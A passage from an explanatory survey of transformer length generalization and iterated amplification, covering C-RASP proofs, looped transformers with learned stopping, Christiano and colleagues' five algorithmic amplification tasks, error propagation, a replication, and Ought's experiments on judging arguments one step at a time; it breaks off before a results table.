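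RASP-L was defined too loosely for anyone to prove that a task has no RASP-L program, so a failure to find one could mean that nobody had looked hard enough. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count positions and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals.

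An exact definition let them prove that some tasks are out of reach, including parity, adding numbers of any length and copying arbitrary strings. For copying, they showed that the information passing from the first half of the input to the second grows only logarithmically with the input's length, while the information in the string grows linearly.

They also proved that an idealized learner will length-generalize on any task with a C-RASP program once its training inputs are long enough. This learner fits all inputs up to the training length exactly and is biased toward simple networks. The theorem does not give the required training length, and ordinary training may behave differently.

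In experiments, though, the theory predicted results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Of 8 algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded on those that have a program and failed on the others. Huang and colleagues also tested transformers on 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize). They found programs for 13, and the transformers generalized on all of these. They proved that the other 4 have no program. One task the transformers failed was deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b, which is easy for a recurrent network.

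*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a similar split with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500, and the split held across random seeds.

Bounded parity, where a string can contain at most k ones, seems to be a counterexample. Transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even for k = 50, although they should generalize because a C-RASP program can check every possible count. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this failure by the amount of data required. They prove that a number of examples exponential in k is enough for bounded parity, while a number polynomial in k is enough to learn whether a string has more than k ones. In their experiments, transformers also generalize much better on the second task. But the proof gives only an upper bound for bounded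 parity, so it does not show that training needs that many examples. For C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can calculate how long the training inputs have to be.

### Looped transformers and when to stop

C-RASP describes transformers with a fixed number of layers. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on a longer input without more weights. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, looped a block of three layers, adding the original input again before each pass. They trained on problems shorter than 20 symbols and tested on lengths from 20 to 60. Unlike some other methods, theirs did not use the model's own answers to extend the training range.

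They compared four ways of choosing the number of passes during training: always 20, equal to the input length n, a random number within 5 of n, and a learned rule. In the learned rule, a small unit estimates the probability r of stopping after each pass, if the model has not already stopped. The probability of stopping after the third pass, for example, is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)r₃. Training draws a stopping point at random, measures the error there, and makes stopping points with low error more likely.

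The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over the longer lengths and over 32 training runs for addition and 18 for copying. "Best pass" uses the correct answer to pick the best number of passes, so it shows what the network could achieve with perfect stopping. "Own rule" picks the number of passes without using the correct answer.

| Passes in training | Addition, best pass | Addition, own rule | Copying, best pass | Copying, own rule |
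|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| n | 22.1% | 14.3% | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| n ± 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 43.2% | 41.3% |

Learned stopping gave the best results on addition, but even with the best pass its average accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits. The accuracy of ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers fell sharply on inputs longer than those in training, so adding separate layers was not a substitute for looping.

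As in the sorting study, networks that did equally well at the training lengths could differ greatly at longer ones. On addition, the standard deviation of best-pass accuracy between runs was 9.9 percentage points with n passes and 2.7 with learned stopping. Random stopping reduces variation because the network has to give the right answer after several different numbers of passes. Kuo and colleagues got a similar benefit without randomness by averaging the error over all passes within 5 of n.

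More consistent results were not always more accurate. On copying, the standard deviation across runs was 13.2 points with n passes and 2.7 with learned stopping, but learned stopping had the lowest best-pass accuracy of the four methods. Its runs agreed because they had all learned a procedure that works poorly on longer strings.

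## Iterated amplification: five tasks and the training procedure

In iterated amplification, a network learns from answers it has helped to produce, whereas the networks in the earlier experiments learned from correct answers or traces that a program supplied. Christiano and colleagues call this network X and its supervisor H. H stands for a human expert who can split a question into smaller ones, but in their experiments H is a hand-written program. In the *amplification* step, H puts the smaller questions to X and uses the replies to answer the original question. Training then adjusts X to give the same answer in one call, without H, which is called *distillation*.

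The method depends on H and several copies of X answering better together than X does alone. Even if ten calls to X improve the answer only slightly, X can still learn from the better answer. H can then use the improved X to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare this with the base cases and reduction rules of a recursive algorithm. In their example, a model that can add, multiply single digits and multiply by ten can find 8 × 17 by splitting it into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. After being trained to answer 136 directly, the model can use 8 × 17 as a step in larger multiplications.

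### Powers of a permutation

A *permutation* σ rearranges N elements, sending each to a different place. The task called permutation powering asks for σᵏ(x), the element reached from x after k steps of σ. Suppose that σ contains the cycle 1→3→5→2→1, so σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 5, σ(5) = 2 and σ(2) = 1. H splits questions about powers with two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

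To find σ⁵(1), H therefore applies the square twice and then takes one more step:

| Subquestion | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ²(1)? | X | 5 |
| What is σ²(5)? | X | 1 |
| What is σ(1)? | The environment | 3 |

H answers 3, and following the cycle for five steps confirms it. The last subquestion is a *primitive question*, meaning that it concerns a single fact and the environment always answers it correctly. H never sees the whole permutation and learns about it only through such questions.

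Without X, H would have to keep splitting the question until only single steps remained. The fifth power would take 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 lookups and the 63rd would take 31 + 31 + 1 = 63, so splitting saves no lookups over following the arrows one at a time. In one amplification step for the 63rd power, however, H asks X only two subquestions, both about the 31st power, and looks up one fact. X must already be able to compute 31st powers, which it learned with the help of 15th powers, and so on down to squares and cubes. H can find those with lookups alone.

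### Four processes at once

If H were a person, asking H to help with every training question would take far too long. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second network, H′, to imitate H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. A program draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. The program stores a transcript of Q, the subquestions and their answers Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, and H's final answer A. The number of subquestions, k, is fixed in advance.
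2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict each decision that H made, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
3. The program draws more questions. H′ and X answer them together, with H′ in H's place, and the program stores only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs to go from the question to the answer in a single call.

The transcript for σ⁵(1) contains four decisions for H′ to predict. From the question alone, H′ should predict that H will ask for σ²(1). After the reply 5, it should predict that H will ask for σ²(5), and after the reply 1, that H will ask for σ(1). After the reply 3, it should predict the final answer, 3. H′ can copy symbols from earlier steps, so it can use the 5 from the first reply in the second subquestion without any information about σ. Like H, it receives only questions and answers. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much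 less data than X, because splitting a question and combining the replies is easier than answering the question directly.

X answers at random at first, but H can answer some questions using only primitive questions, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X gives correct squares and cubes, H can use them to find powers from 4 to 7. Each range of powers that X learns lets H find the next range.

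Errors can build up from level to level. Christiano and colleagues observed that X was always less accurate than the amplified answers it was imitating. The amplified answers at each level were slightly less accurate than X at the level below, because they needed several correct replies from X. To estimate the effect for permutations, suppose that distillation introduces an error in 1% of answers at every level, that errors are independent, and that any wrong reply spoils the final answer. Accuracy is then 99% for squares and cubes, 97% for powers from 4 to 7, and 73% for powers from 32 to 63. With an error rate of 0.1%, accuracy for powers from 32 to 63 would still be 97%. X therefore has to answer the easy questions almost perfectly before it can answer the hard ones reliably.

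### Learning from a moving target

H′ has to predict how H will respond to X's replies, which change during training. X's early replies are mostly nonsense, so in tasks where H can detect nonsense, the early transcripts mostly show H rejecting it. Later transcripts show H combining sensible replies. Training H′ only on the early transcripts would leave it with few examples of the situations that arise once X is competent, so the first two processes continue throughout training.

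The answers X trains on also change during training, because X's own replies help determine them. If one update makes X worse, its next training answers may be worse too. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues generate answers with a copy of X whose weights are averaged over about the last 1,000 training batches, so the copy changes slowly even when X fluctuates. *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning with the same problem, uses a slowly changing copy called a target network. In early experiments, averaging seemed to make training more stable and did not noticeably slow learning. Each run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the copy lagged by at most about 1% of the run.

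### One context, many questions

Each question comes with a *context*, such as the complete permutation. In a realistic case, the context might be a hundred-page design document and the question what its largest risks are. Answering the question requires understanding the whole document, but splitting it into subquestions may not. A human H could therefore supervise work on a document too long to read by looking at small parts of it as needed.

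Most of the computation goes into processing the context, and many questions can share that work. Christiano and colleagues therefore divide X into an encoder, which processes the context once, and a second part, which uses the encoding to answer questions. They sample many questions for each context and reuse the encoding for all of them, as well as for every subquestion that H′ sends to X. Reusing the encoding made training about ten times faster. A batch has 50 contexts, and by the end of training each context has 64 or 128 questions, depending on the task.

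The encoder has six transformer layers and the question-answering part has three, each with eight attention heads. The context is a set of facts. For most tasks, each element has a name made of two letters from a to h, which gives 64 names, and the fact σ(x) = y becomes the name of x followed by the name of y. X turns each letter into a list of 100 numbers, joins these lists, and converts the result into 512 numbers that represent the whole fact. X uses no positional encoding because the facts have no order. Questions attend to the facts but not to one another, so X answers each one independently.

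### Five tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a fresh X for each of five tasks. N is the size of the instance, which is at most 64.

| Task | Context | Questions for X | Primitive questions | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N elements | What is σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63? | What is σ(x)? | Apply half the power twice, with one more step if k is odd |
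| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up the definition of x; if it is f(y, z), find y and z, then look up f |
| Union find | An undirected forest with N vertices in √N separate trees, each with one labelled vertex | What is the label in x's tree? Which vertex is on the path from x to the label? How far away is the label? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label, and which? | Find a vertex y on the path to the label, then ask for the label in y's tree |
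| Wildcard search | A function f of six bits with values −1, 0 or 1, of which N are not zero | What is the sum of f over all inputs that match a pattern? | What is f(x)? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | A directed graph with N vertices and 2N edges | How far is it from x to y? What is the first vertex on the way? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | Find the first vertex z on the way, then ask for the distance from z to y |

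In sequential assignments, a variable can depend on two earlier variables, which can themselves depend on earlier ones. Suppose the definitions are p := 3, q := 5, r := f(p, q) and s := f(r, p), with f(3, 5) = 2 and f(2, 3) = 7. To find s, H looks up its definition, asks X for r and p, receives 2 and 3, and looks up f(2, 3), which is 7. A full-size problem has 64 definitions. The first eight variables have random values from 1 to 8, and each of the other 56 is defined as f of a random pair of earlier variables.

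Splitting questions until only constants remain can take far more steps than necessary here because the same variables come up repeatedly. If every variable after the first two depended on the two before it, finding the 20th this way would require looking up a constant 6,765 times, while evaluating the variables in order would take 20 steps. Christiano and colleagues say that using the decomposition directly as a recursive algorithm is inefficient for all five tasks.

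In wildcard search, the pattern 0∗∗1∗∗ matches every six-bit string with 0 in first place and 1 in fourth. There are 16 of these, so full splitting takes 16 lookups, and with six wildcards it takes 64. H instead asks X for the sums over 00∗1∗∗ and 01∗1∗∗ and adds them. At the full size of N = 64, f is nonzero for every possible input, so X can't save work by ignoring zeros.

A *forest* is a set of separate graphs without loops, called trees. At full size, union find has eight trees with eight vertices each on average, and each tree's label is a number from 1 to 8. The paper's main text describes a simpler task, finding the root of the tree that contains x, but its appendix defines the version with labels given here. The table considerably simplifies the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues print the full steps only for shortest path and say that the steps for union find involve similar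 ideas. By analogy with shortest path, H probably uses distances to the label to choose between candidate vertices.

### Shortest paths and improving a guess

For permutations and wildcards, every subquestion is clearly easier than the original. Finding a shortest path is harder to divide, because H can't tell which way to go without already knowing the distances. Christiano and colleagues solve this with two kinds of question that support each other. To find the distance from x to y, H does the following:

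1. Check whether an edge leads from x to y. If so, answer 1.
2. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and call it z.
3. Check whether an edge leads from x to z. If not, answer "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and add 1.

In these tasks, H returns "?" whenever the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive. By convention, the distance from a vertex to itself is the length of the shortest loop through it, not zero.

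To find the first vertex on the path from x to y, H starts with X's own answer to the same question and tries to improve it:

1. Ask X for the first vertex on the path, and call it z.
2. Choose a second candidate w, at random either by asking X the same question again or by taking a random neighbour of x.
3. Check whether edges lead from x to z and from x to w. If neither candidate passes, answer with a random neighbour of x. If only one passes, answer with that one.
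4. If both pass, ask X how far each is from y, and answer with the closer one.

In the last step, the paper has H ask how far each candidate is "from z". The z must be a mistake for y, because z is itself one of the candidates.

In a graph with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 5→4, H might need to find the first vertex on the shortest path from 1 to 4. X wrongly suggests the neighbour 3, and the random neighbour is 2. If X correctly gives the distance to 4 as one step from 2 and two steps from 3, H answers 2. X trains on this answer and becomes more likely to suggest 2 in similar situations.

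A simplified calculation shows how quickly such guesses can improve. Suppose that x has two outgoing edges, only one of which begins a shortest path, and that X picks the right one half the time, independently each time H asks. Suppose also that X's distances are correct and that H chooses each source for w half the time. The final answer is then wrong only if both candidates are wrong, so H is right 75% of the time. If X learns to match H's accuracy after each round, H is right 91% of the time in the next round and 97% in the one after.

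The random neighbour matters because X might always give the same wrong answer. Asking it again would then add nothing, and H would never find the better edge. A random neighbour gives every edge out of x a chance to be chosen in the comparison, which matters most early in training, when X has learned little about the graph.

Short distances become accurate first. H can find distances of 1 by checking edges, so X can soon learn them. To find a distance of 2, H needs a correct first vertex and a distance of 1 from there, and longer distances build on shorter ones in the same way. If X suggests a detour but gives the right distance for the rest of the way, H's answer is too long rather than too short, so the comparison between candidates can correct it.

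Evans and colleagues relate the decomposition to a standard shortest-path recursion, which is essentially the update that the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats. That update takes a minimum over all neighbours, so it would need a subquestion for each one. H instead compares only two candidates at a time and relies on repeated training to find the best.

### The curriculum and the choice of questions

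The maximum instance size grows from 8 to 64, increasing whenever X reaches 85% accuracy on its training data. This accuracy excludes answers of "?", which are easy to predict but don't show that X has learned the task. Half the instances have the current maximum size. The others have sizes from 8 up to that maximum, drawn from a *power law*, a distribution in which each size's probability is proportional to a power of that size.

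The curriculum is unrelated to decomposition, because every subquestion concerns the same context as the original question. When H splits a question about a power of a 64-element permutation, X must still answer questions about 64 elements, but with a smaller power. Christiano and colleagues found that ordinary supervised learning also needed the curriculum to learn the tasks in a reasonable time, even with correct answers to train on.

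X learns only from the questions in its training distribution, so the distribution has to include every subquestion that H might ask. Suppose training included only powers from 32 to 63. To answer these questions, H needs X to find powers from 16 to 31. X would never have trained on those, so its replies would remain guesses. The answers H built from them, which X trains on, would also be guesses, and X could not begin to learn.

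Drawing the power evenly from 2 to 63 would include all the subquestions, but it would make the most important ones rare. Christiano and colleagues instead first choose the number of binary digits in k, from two to six, and then choose the digits after the leading 1 at random:

| Power k | Share of questions if k is drawn evenly | Share in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 3% | 20% |
| 4 to 7 | 6% | 20% |
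| 8 to 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 16 to 31 | 26% | 20% |
| 32 to 63 | 52% | 20% |

Halving a power in one row always gives a power in the row above, so X trains on every level equally. Wildcard search questions similarly contain one to six wildcards, with each number equally likely. For the other three tasks, random questions about the context were enough.

This would be much harder in a realistic application. The designers would start with the questions they care about and have to work out which subquestions a human might ask about them, and which further subquestions those would lead to. The mix of questions also matters because it determines how X divides its limited capacity among them. If the distribution consisted mainly of obscure subquestions, X would have less capacity for the questions people want answered.

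### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Iterated amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, a method for learning board games that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The method alternates between an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice is a neural network that suggests moves immediately. The expert is a slower *tree search* that explores many possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. In each round, the apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert analyses those positions, and a new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next search towards promising moves.

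They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. For each move, the search simulated 10,000 games. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Better intuition therefore improved play much more than a longer search did, just as a better X lets H answer harder questions with the same number of subquestions.

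*AlphaZero* applies the same idea to chess, shogi and Go. As described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network looks at a position and outputs move probabilities p and a prediction v of the game's result. A tree search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities π. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimizes

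(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum is over all moves a. The second part trains the network to imitate the search. The first part trains it to predict z, the actual result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of the game determine z, whatever the network or the search predicted.

Christiano and colleagues say the main difference is that their method has no such external objective. X learns only to imitate the amplified answers, which corresponds to the second part of AlphaZero's formula. The table compares the methods:

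| | Expert iteration and AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network that suggests moves | X, which answers in one call |
| Slow process | Tree search guided by the network | H or H′, which puts subquestions to X |
| What defines success | The result of the game under its rules | How H splits questions and combines the replies |

According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch. The primitive questions do provide correct information from outside, but only about single facts, and no one scores X on finding the 63rd power or a path of ten steps.

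If H's method is wrong, nothing in training will correct it. Suppose H left out the extra step for odd powers and so answered σ⁵(1) with 1 instead of 3. X could learn this faulty rule as well as the right one, match more than 85% of its training answers and move on to larger permutations. In these experiments, a comparison with the ground truth would reveal the mistake, but for tasks without a ground truth, someone would have to notice it another way. A faulty search in AlphaZero would also produce bad training data, but it would tend to lose games, and z would record the losses.

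*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the method's limit. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers questions with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) leads towards a model that gives the same answers as its own amplified version. Such a model would behave like an enormous tree of humans who consult one another. Reaching this limit exactly would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

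For permutation powering, we can check that the limit is correct. A model that always agrees with its amplified version must be right about squares and cubes, because H finds those from facts alone. It must then be right about powers from 4 to 7, which H builds from squares and cubes, and so on up to 63. This argument requires each of H's steps to be right. Deciding which of two transit systems is better also involves value judgements in H's steps, such as which risks are acceptable, and no fact about the context can settle those.

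Both methods belong to an older family. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly looks for improvements to the current way of acting and trains a model to adopt them. Christiano and colleagues also compare these methods to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small problems first and stores the answers in a table to help solve larger ones. X replaces the table, which would need a separate entry for every question about every permutation. X can answer questions about permutations it has never seen, though not always correctly.

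Researchers still use the version with an external objective for tasks where a program can recognize success. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robot learns to rearrange objects by searching through plans in simulation. After every few rounds of search, the system trains two models on the results. One proposes actions, and the other predicts the probability that an action leads to success, using the share of explored continuations that completed the task as its training target. The simulator determines whether a plan worked, so a human supervisor doesn't have to define success through a decomposition.

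### Decomposition only during training

Recursive neural programs, such as the quicksort of Cai and colleagues, still divide problems after training, so a longer list requires more calls. In iterated amplification, the finished X answers in a single call. H and H′ split questions only to produce training data, and they split each question only once.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) compares this to using a value network in a board game. A value network estimates what a tree search from a given position would find, without running the search. Similarly, X learns to predict the answer that a tree of subquestions would produce, without working through the tree.

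X may be able to do this because it can work on the whole context at once. H follows one element through the permutation step by step, so the 63rd power takes 63 lookups. But one attention layer could in principle find the square of a permutation for all 64 elements together, by looking up where each element's successor goes. A second layer could square the result to get the fourth power, and five layers would reach the 32nd. X's encoder has six layers, so an exact shortcut of the kind Liu and colleagues describe is possible, but this doesn't show that X uses one.

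Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as important because, although interesting problems can often be divided into independent parts, solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. But X processes the whole context in one call, so the kind of proof that Cai and colleagues gave for their recursive networks does not apply. H's decomposition can be right even if X has not learned to give the right answers.

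Some questions may also be too hard to answer in a single call. Evans and colleagues point out that a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call even with correct answers to train on, so it would also fail with amplification. More generally, a tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and one call may not be able to reproduce its result. AlphaZero's network doesn't reproduce perfect play either, and AlphaZero still searches during matches. Evans and colleagues suggest using iterated amplification similarly, with the trained model splitting hard questions at test time and answering easy ones directly.

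## Iterated amplification: results, replication and objections

### Comparison with supervised learning

Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on each of the five tasks by amplification and by ordinary supervised learning on the ground truth, to measure how much X loses by never training on correct answers. Amplification solved every task and needed at worst modestly more training steps than supervised learning. They plot learning curves and do not give final accuracies as numbers, but Evans and colleagues summarize the main result as amplification coming close to the supervised model's performance. Christiano and colleagues had not expected amplification to learn as fast as supervised learning, and considered almost as fast good enough.

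Amplification also takes about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X must first produce the training answers. Each answer requires between 3 and 10 calls to both networks. X then trains on it about ten times, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as training on it. If X used each answer only once, producing the answers would take up most of the computation. The drawback of reuse is that X spends part of its time imitating answers that an earlier, less accurate X helped produce. A parallel worker generated the answers during training, so the runs did not take longer in real time.

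A third of the held-out test instances had size 64, a third had size 8, and the rest were spread evenly over the sizes in between. Christiano and colleagues chose this mix to show progress throughout training, and they say the curves look essentially the same on the hardest instances that X had reached so far. But a single score on this mix is hard to interpret. A network that solved every instance below size 64 and none at 64 would score 67%. A score of 95% could mean 85% at size 64 and perfect answers elsewhere.

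Christiano and colleagues' experiments do not test length generalization. They report no results above size 64, and their input format does not allow larger sizes. Four of the tasks have only 64 two-letter names for their elements, and in wildcard search the function takes six bits, so it has only 64 possible inputs.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification called H far less often:

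| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

These numbers measure different things. A label is the correct answer to a complete question, while a call to H only demonstrates how to split a question or combine the replies. X still needs a very large number of answers to train on, but H′ and X produce all of them without calling H. If X uses each answer ten times, the training batches of a run can hold at most 32 to 128 million different answers, depending on the task and the length of the run.

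The count also leaves out the primitive questions. The environment supplies the correct answer whenever H′ looks up a fact, which happens millions of times in a run.

The small number of calls would matter most if H were a person. At five minutes each, the 24,000 calls for shortest path would take 2,000 hours, while labelling ten million questions directly would take more than 800,000. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating a person might require a high-quality language model, but they still expect an advantage over direct labelling.

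### When errors grow and when training removes them

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of X and of the amplified answers separately for each range of powers. The amplified answers for squares and cubes soon became almost perfect, and the higher ranges followed in order. X was always a little behind the answers it was imitating. Accuracy dropped whenever the curriculum moved to larger permutations.

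Suppose X is right 98% of the time at one level, and an answer at the next level needs two correct replies. If the errors are independent, the amplified answer is right 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96% of the time. If X tends to err on the same difficult permutations, the two replies are more often wrong together, and the accuracy is between 96% and 98%.

If X learned to reproduce its training answers exactly, including the wrong ones, the error rate would almost double at every level. But X may also fail to learn some of the errors. If it removes a share r of them and adds none of its own, an error rate of e becomes about

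2(1 − r)e

at the next level. Errors therefore shrink if X removes more than half of them and grow if it removes less than half. With n replies instead of two, X has to remove more than 1 − 1/n of the errors, which is 90% for ten replies.

In practice, distillation also adds errors. If X removes three quarters of the errors in its training answers but adds errors in 0.5% of cases, its error rate settles at about 1% however many levels there are.

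X can remove an error only if the error doesn't follow a pattern. Suppose 4% of the training answers for fourth powers are wrong, and each wrong answer is a random element. Because X keeps seeing new permutations, it can't predict which answers will be wrong. The best it can do is give the correct element a probability of 96% every time. If it then always outputs the most probable element, it makes no mistakes.

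Suppose instead that X always goes to the wrong place after element 12. The wrong answers follow a rule, and X can learn that rule as well as it learns the correct one. The mistake carries over to the next level, and because longer paths are more likely to pass through element 12, the share of wrong answers grows with the power.

Asking several copies of X has the same limitation. If each copy erred independently 2% of the time, a majority vote among three would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, using three times the computation. But copies of the same network share their systematic mistakes, which a vote would not correct.

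### A supervisor that fails

Christiano and Shlegeris released their code but did not intend it to be used for reproducing their results. William Saunders and Richard Möhn adapted it so that other people could run it. Saunders added an option to use a looped transformer and a new task, checking whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Möhn added a way to make the supervisor fail. In their version, a tiny model learns permutation powering to nearly 100% accuracy in about 4,000 training steps, which takes roughly 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. This result is a useful check that the training procedure works, but it is not an independent replication, because their version builds on the original code and uses much easier tasks.

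In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn says he wanted to know when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. He also asked whether the method always needs *reliability amplification*, an extra step that makes answers more dependable, for example by letting several copies of X discuss and vote.

Möhn was encouraged that, in his small experiments, X became more reliable than its supervisor, the whole amplified system of H′ and the copies of X whose answers X learns to imitate. Christiano and colleagues had instead found that X was always less accurate than the amplified answers. Both observations can be true if the errors were of different kinds. If Möhn's artificial failures occurred at random, they contained no pattern for X to learn. In the original experiments, the errors came from the networks themselves, and X was still learning to match answers that kept improving.

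Möhn says the experiments yielded few insights. Small models on easy tasks let him find mistakes quickly, but most of the other results only confirmed his understanding of the code, and mistakes in his set-up made the rest useless.

Möhn had planned to move on to reinforcement learning, which the results he described do not cover. The supervisor would then score X's answers instead of supplying answers to imitate, and random failures may do less harm. Suppose the supervisor gives good answers 1 point and bad answers 0, but swaps the two scores 1% of the time. A good answer still earns 0.99 points on average and a bad one 0.01, so X does best by always giving good answers. Möhn writes in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected his applications for further grants, and he left the field.

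### Would it work outside algorithmic tasks?

In all these experiments, H is a program that always splits questions correctly. The experiments therefore don't show whether people could do the same, or whether a network could learn the messier ways people would do it. Christiano and colleagues think the method is likely to work on real tasks, because human organizations often achieve more than individuals can, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel. Each copy is trained only to answer the question it receives, so H does not have to deal with office politics or conflicting incentives.

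In Christiano and colleagues' example of comparing two transit systems, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost would lead to further questions about comparable projects, maintenance, and disruption during construction. If H could not combine the replies, another copy of X could answer the original question given the replies. They expect this copy to do better than one that had not seen the replies.

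This depends on the replies being helpful. A precise but wrong cost estimate might mislead X more than no estimate. The comparison with organizations is also imperfect, because employees talk to one another and remember earlier projects, while each copy of X answers its subquestion independently.

A related problem is that the environment in the experiments never answers primitive questions wrongly. If each lookup had an independent 1% chance of failing, a 63rd power that requires 63 lookups would be right only 53% of the time, unless distillation removed some of the errors. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which people supply the solutions to the easiest problems. The hope is that people can answer small questions reliably even when the whole problem is too hard for them. This seems reasonable for whether a bus line stops at the hospital, but less so for how many people would use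 the line.

Evans and colleagues also point out that Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task. A question about shortest paths leads only to more questions about the same graph, while one about a transit system leads to questions about engineering, prices and people's habits.

Even school mathematics mixes several skills. In an example from Evans and colleagues, g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and the task is to find the derivative of f at x = 1. A model could solve it in three steps:

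1. Write f as a polynomial, which gives 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. Differentiate it, which gives 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. Insert x = 1, which gives 9.

Evans and colleagues proposed using amplification to train a single model on a large collection of high-school problems. A transformer trained on this collection with correct answers had scored 76% on problems like those in training and 50% on problems with quantities outside the training range. The group suggested that splitting problems at test time might improve the second score, but they were only outlining projects for others. Current language models answer many kinds of question with one set of weights, so the variety of subquestions is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019, though this doesn't show whether amplification could train such a model.

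### The limits of distillation

Distillation can fail even with a perfect H and a versatile model, because a single call to the model cannot in general reproduce the result of an exponentially large tree of calls. If every question splits into two for d levels, the bottom level has 2ᵈ questions, which is about a thousand for 10 levels and a billion for 30. According to Evans and colleagues, this limit applies whatever model is used as X.

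The 2018 tasks hardly test this limit, because their trees repeat the same questions. A permutation of 64 elements has only 62 × 64 = 3,968 different questions about powers from 2 to 63. A graph with 64 vertices has 4,096 distances, and wildcard search has 3⁶ = 729 patterns. An ordinary program could answer them all by dynamic programming with a small table. X therefore only has to learn a manageable computation, even if H's method of splitting makes it look much larger. When most branches of a tree lead to new questions, as in chess, a small table cannot hold all the answers.

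As with AlphaZero, an approximation can still be valuable, and the trained model can split the hardest questions at test time. This requires X to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A *calibrated* model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose that X tries every question in a single call, reports low confidence on the 20% it cannot answer, and makes ten more calls for each of those. It then averages three calls per question instead of ten. However, X will not split a question if it is confident in a wrong answer.

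Evans and colleagues expect distilled models to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, which would cause problems during and after training. They also cite work that found convolutional networks (used mainly for images) were poorly calibrated by default, although a simple correction helped.

### Experiments with people

Ought, a research organization, studied whether people can solve difficult problems by dividing them into small pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy can have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. *Factored cognition* means splitting thinking in this way, so that each person does a small and mostly independent part without knowing the whole problem.

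In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can recognize a bad argument when each person sees only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations to undermine the argument.

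The judges did not see the review. Some judged how well the quotations supported a single subclaim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. It compared arguments with subclaims to simpler ones that supported the main claim directly with quotations, and to the claim on its own. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted:

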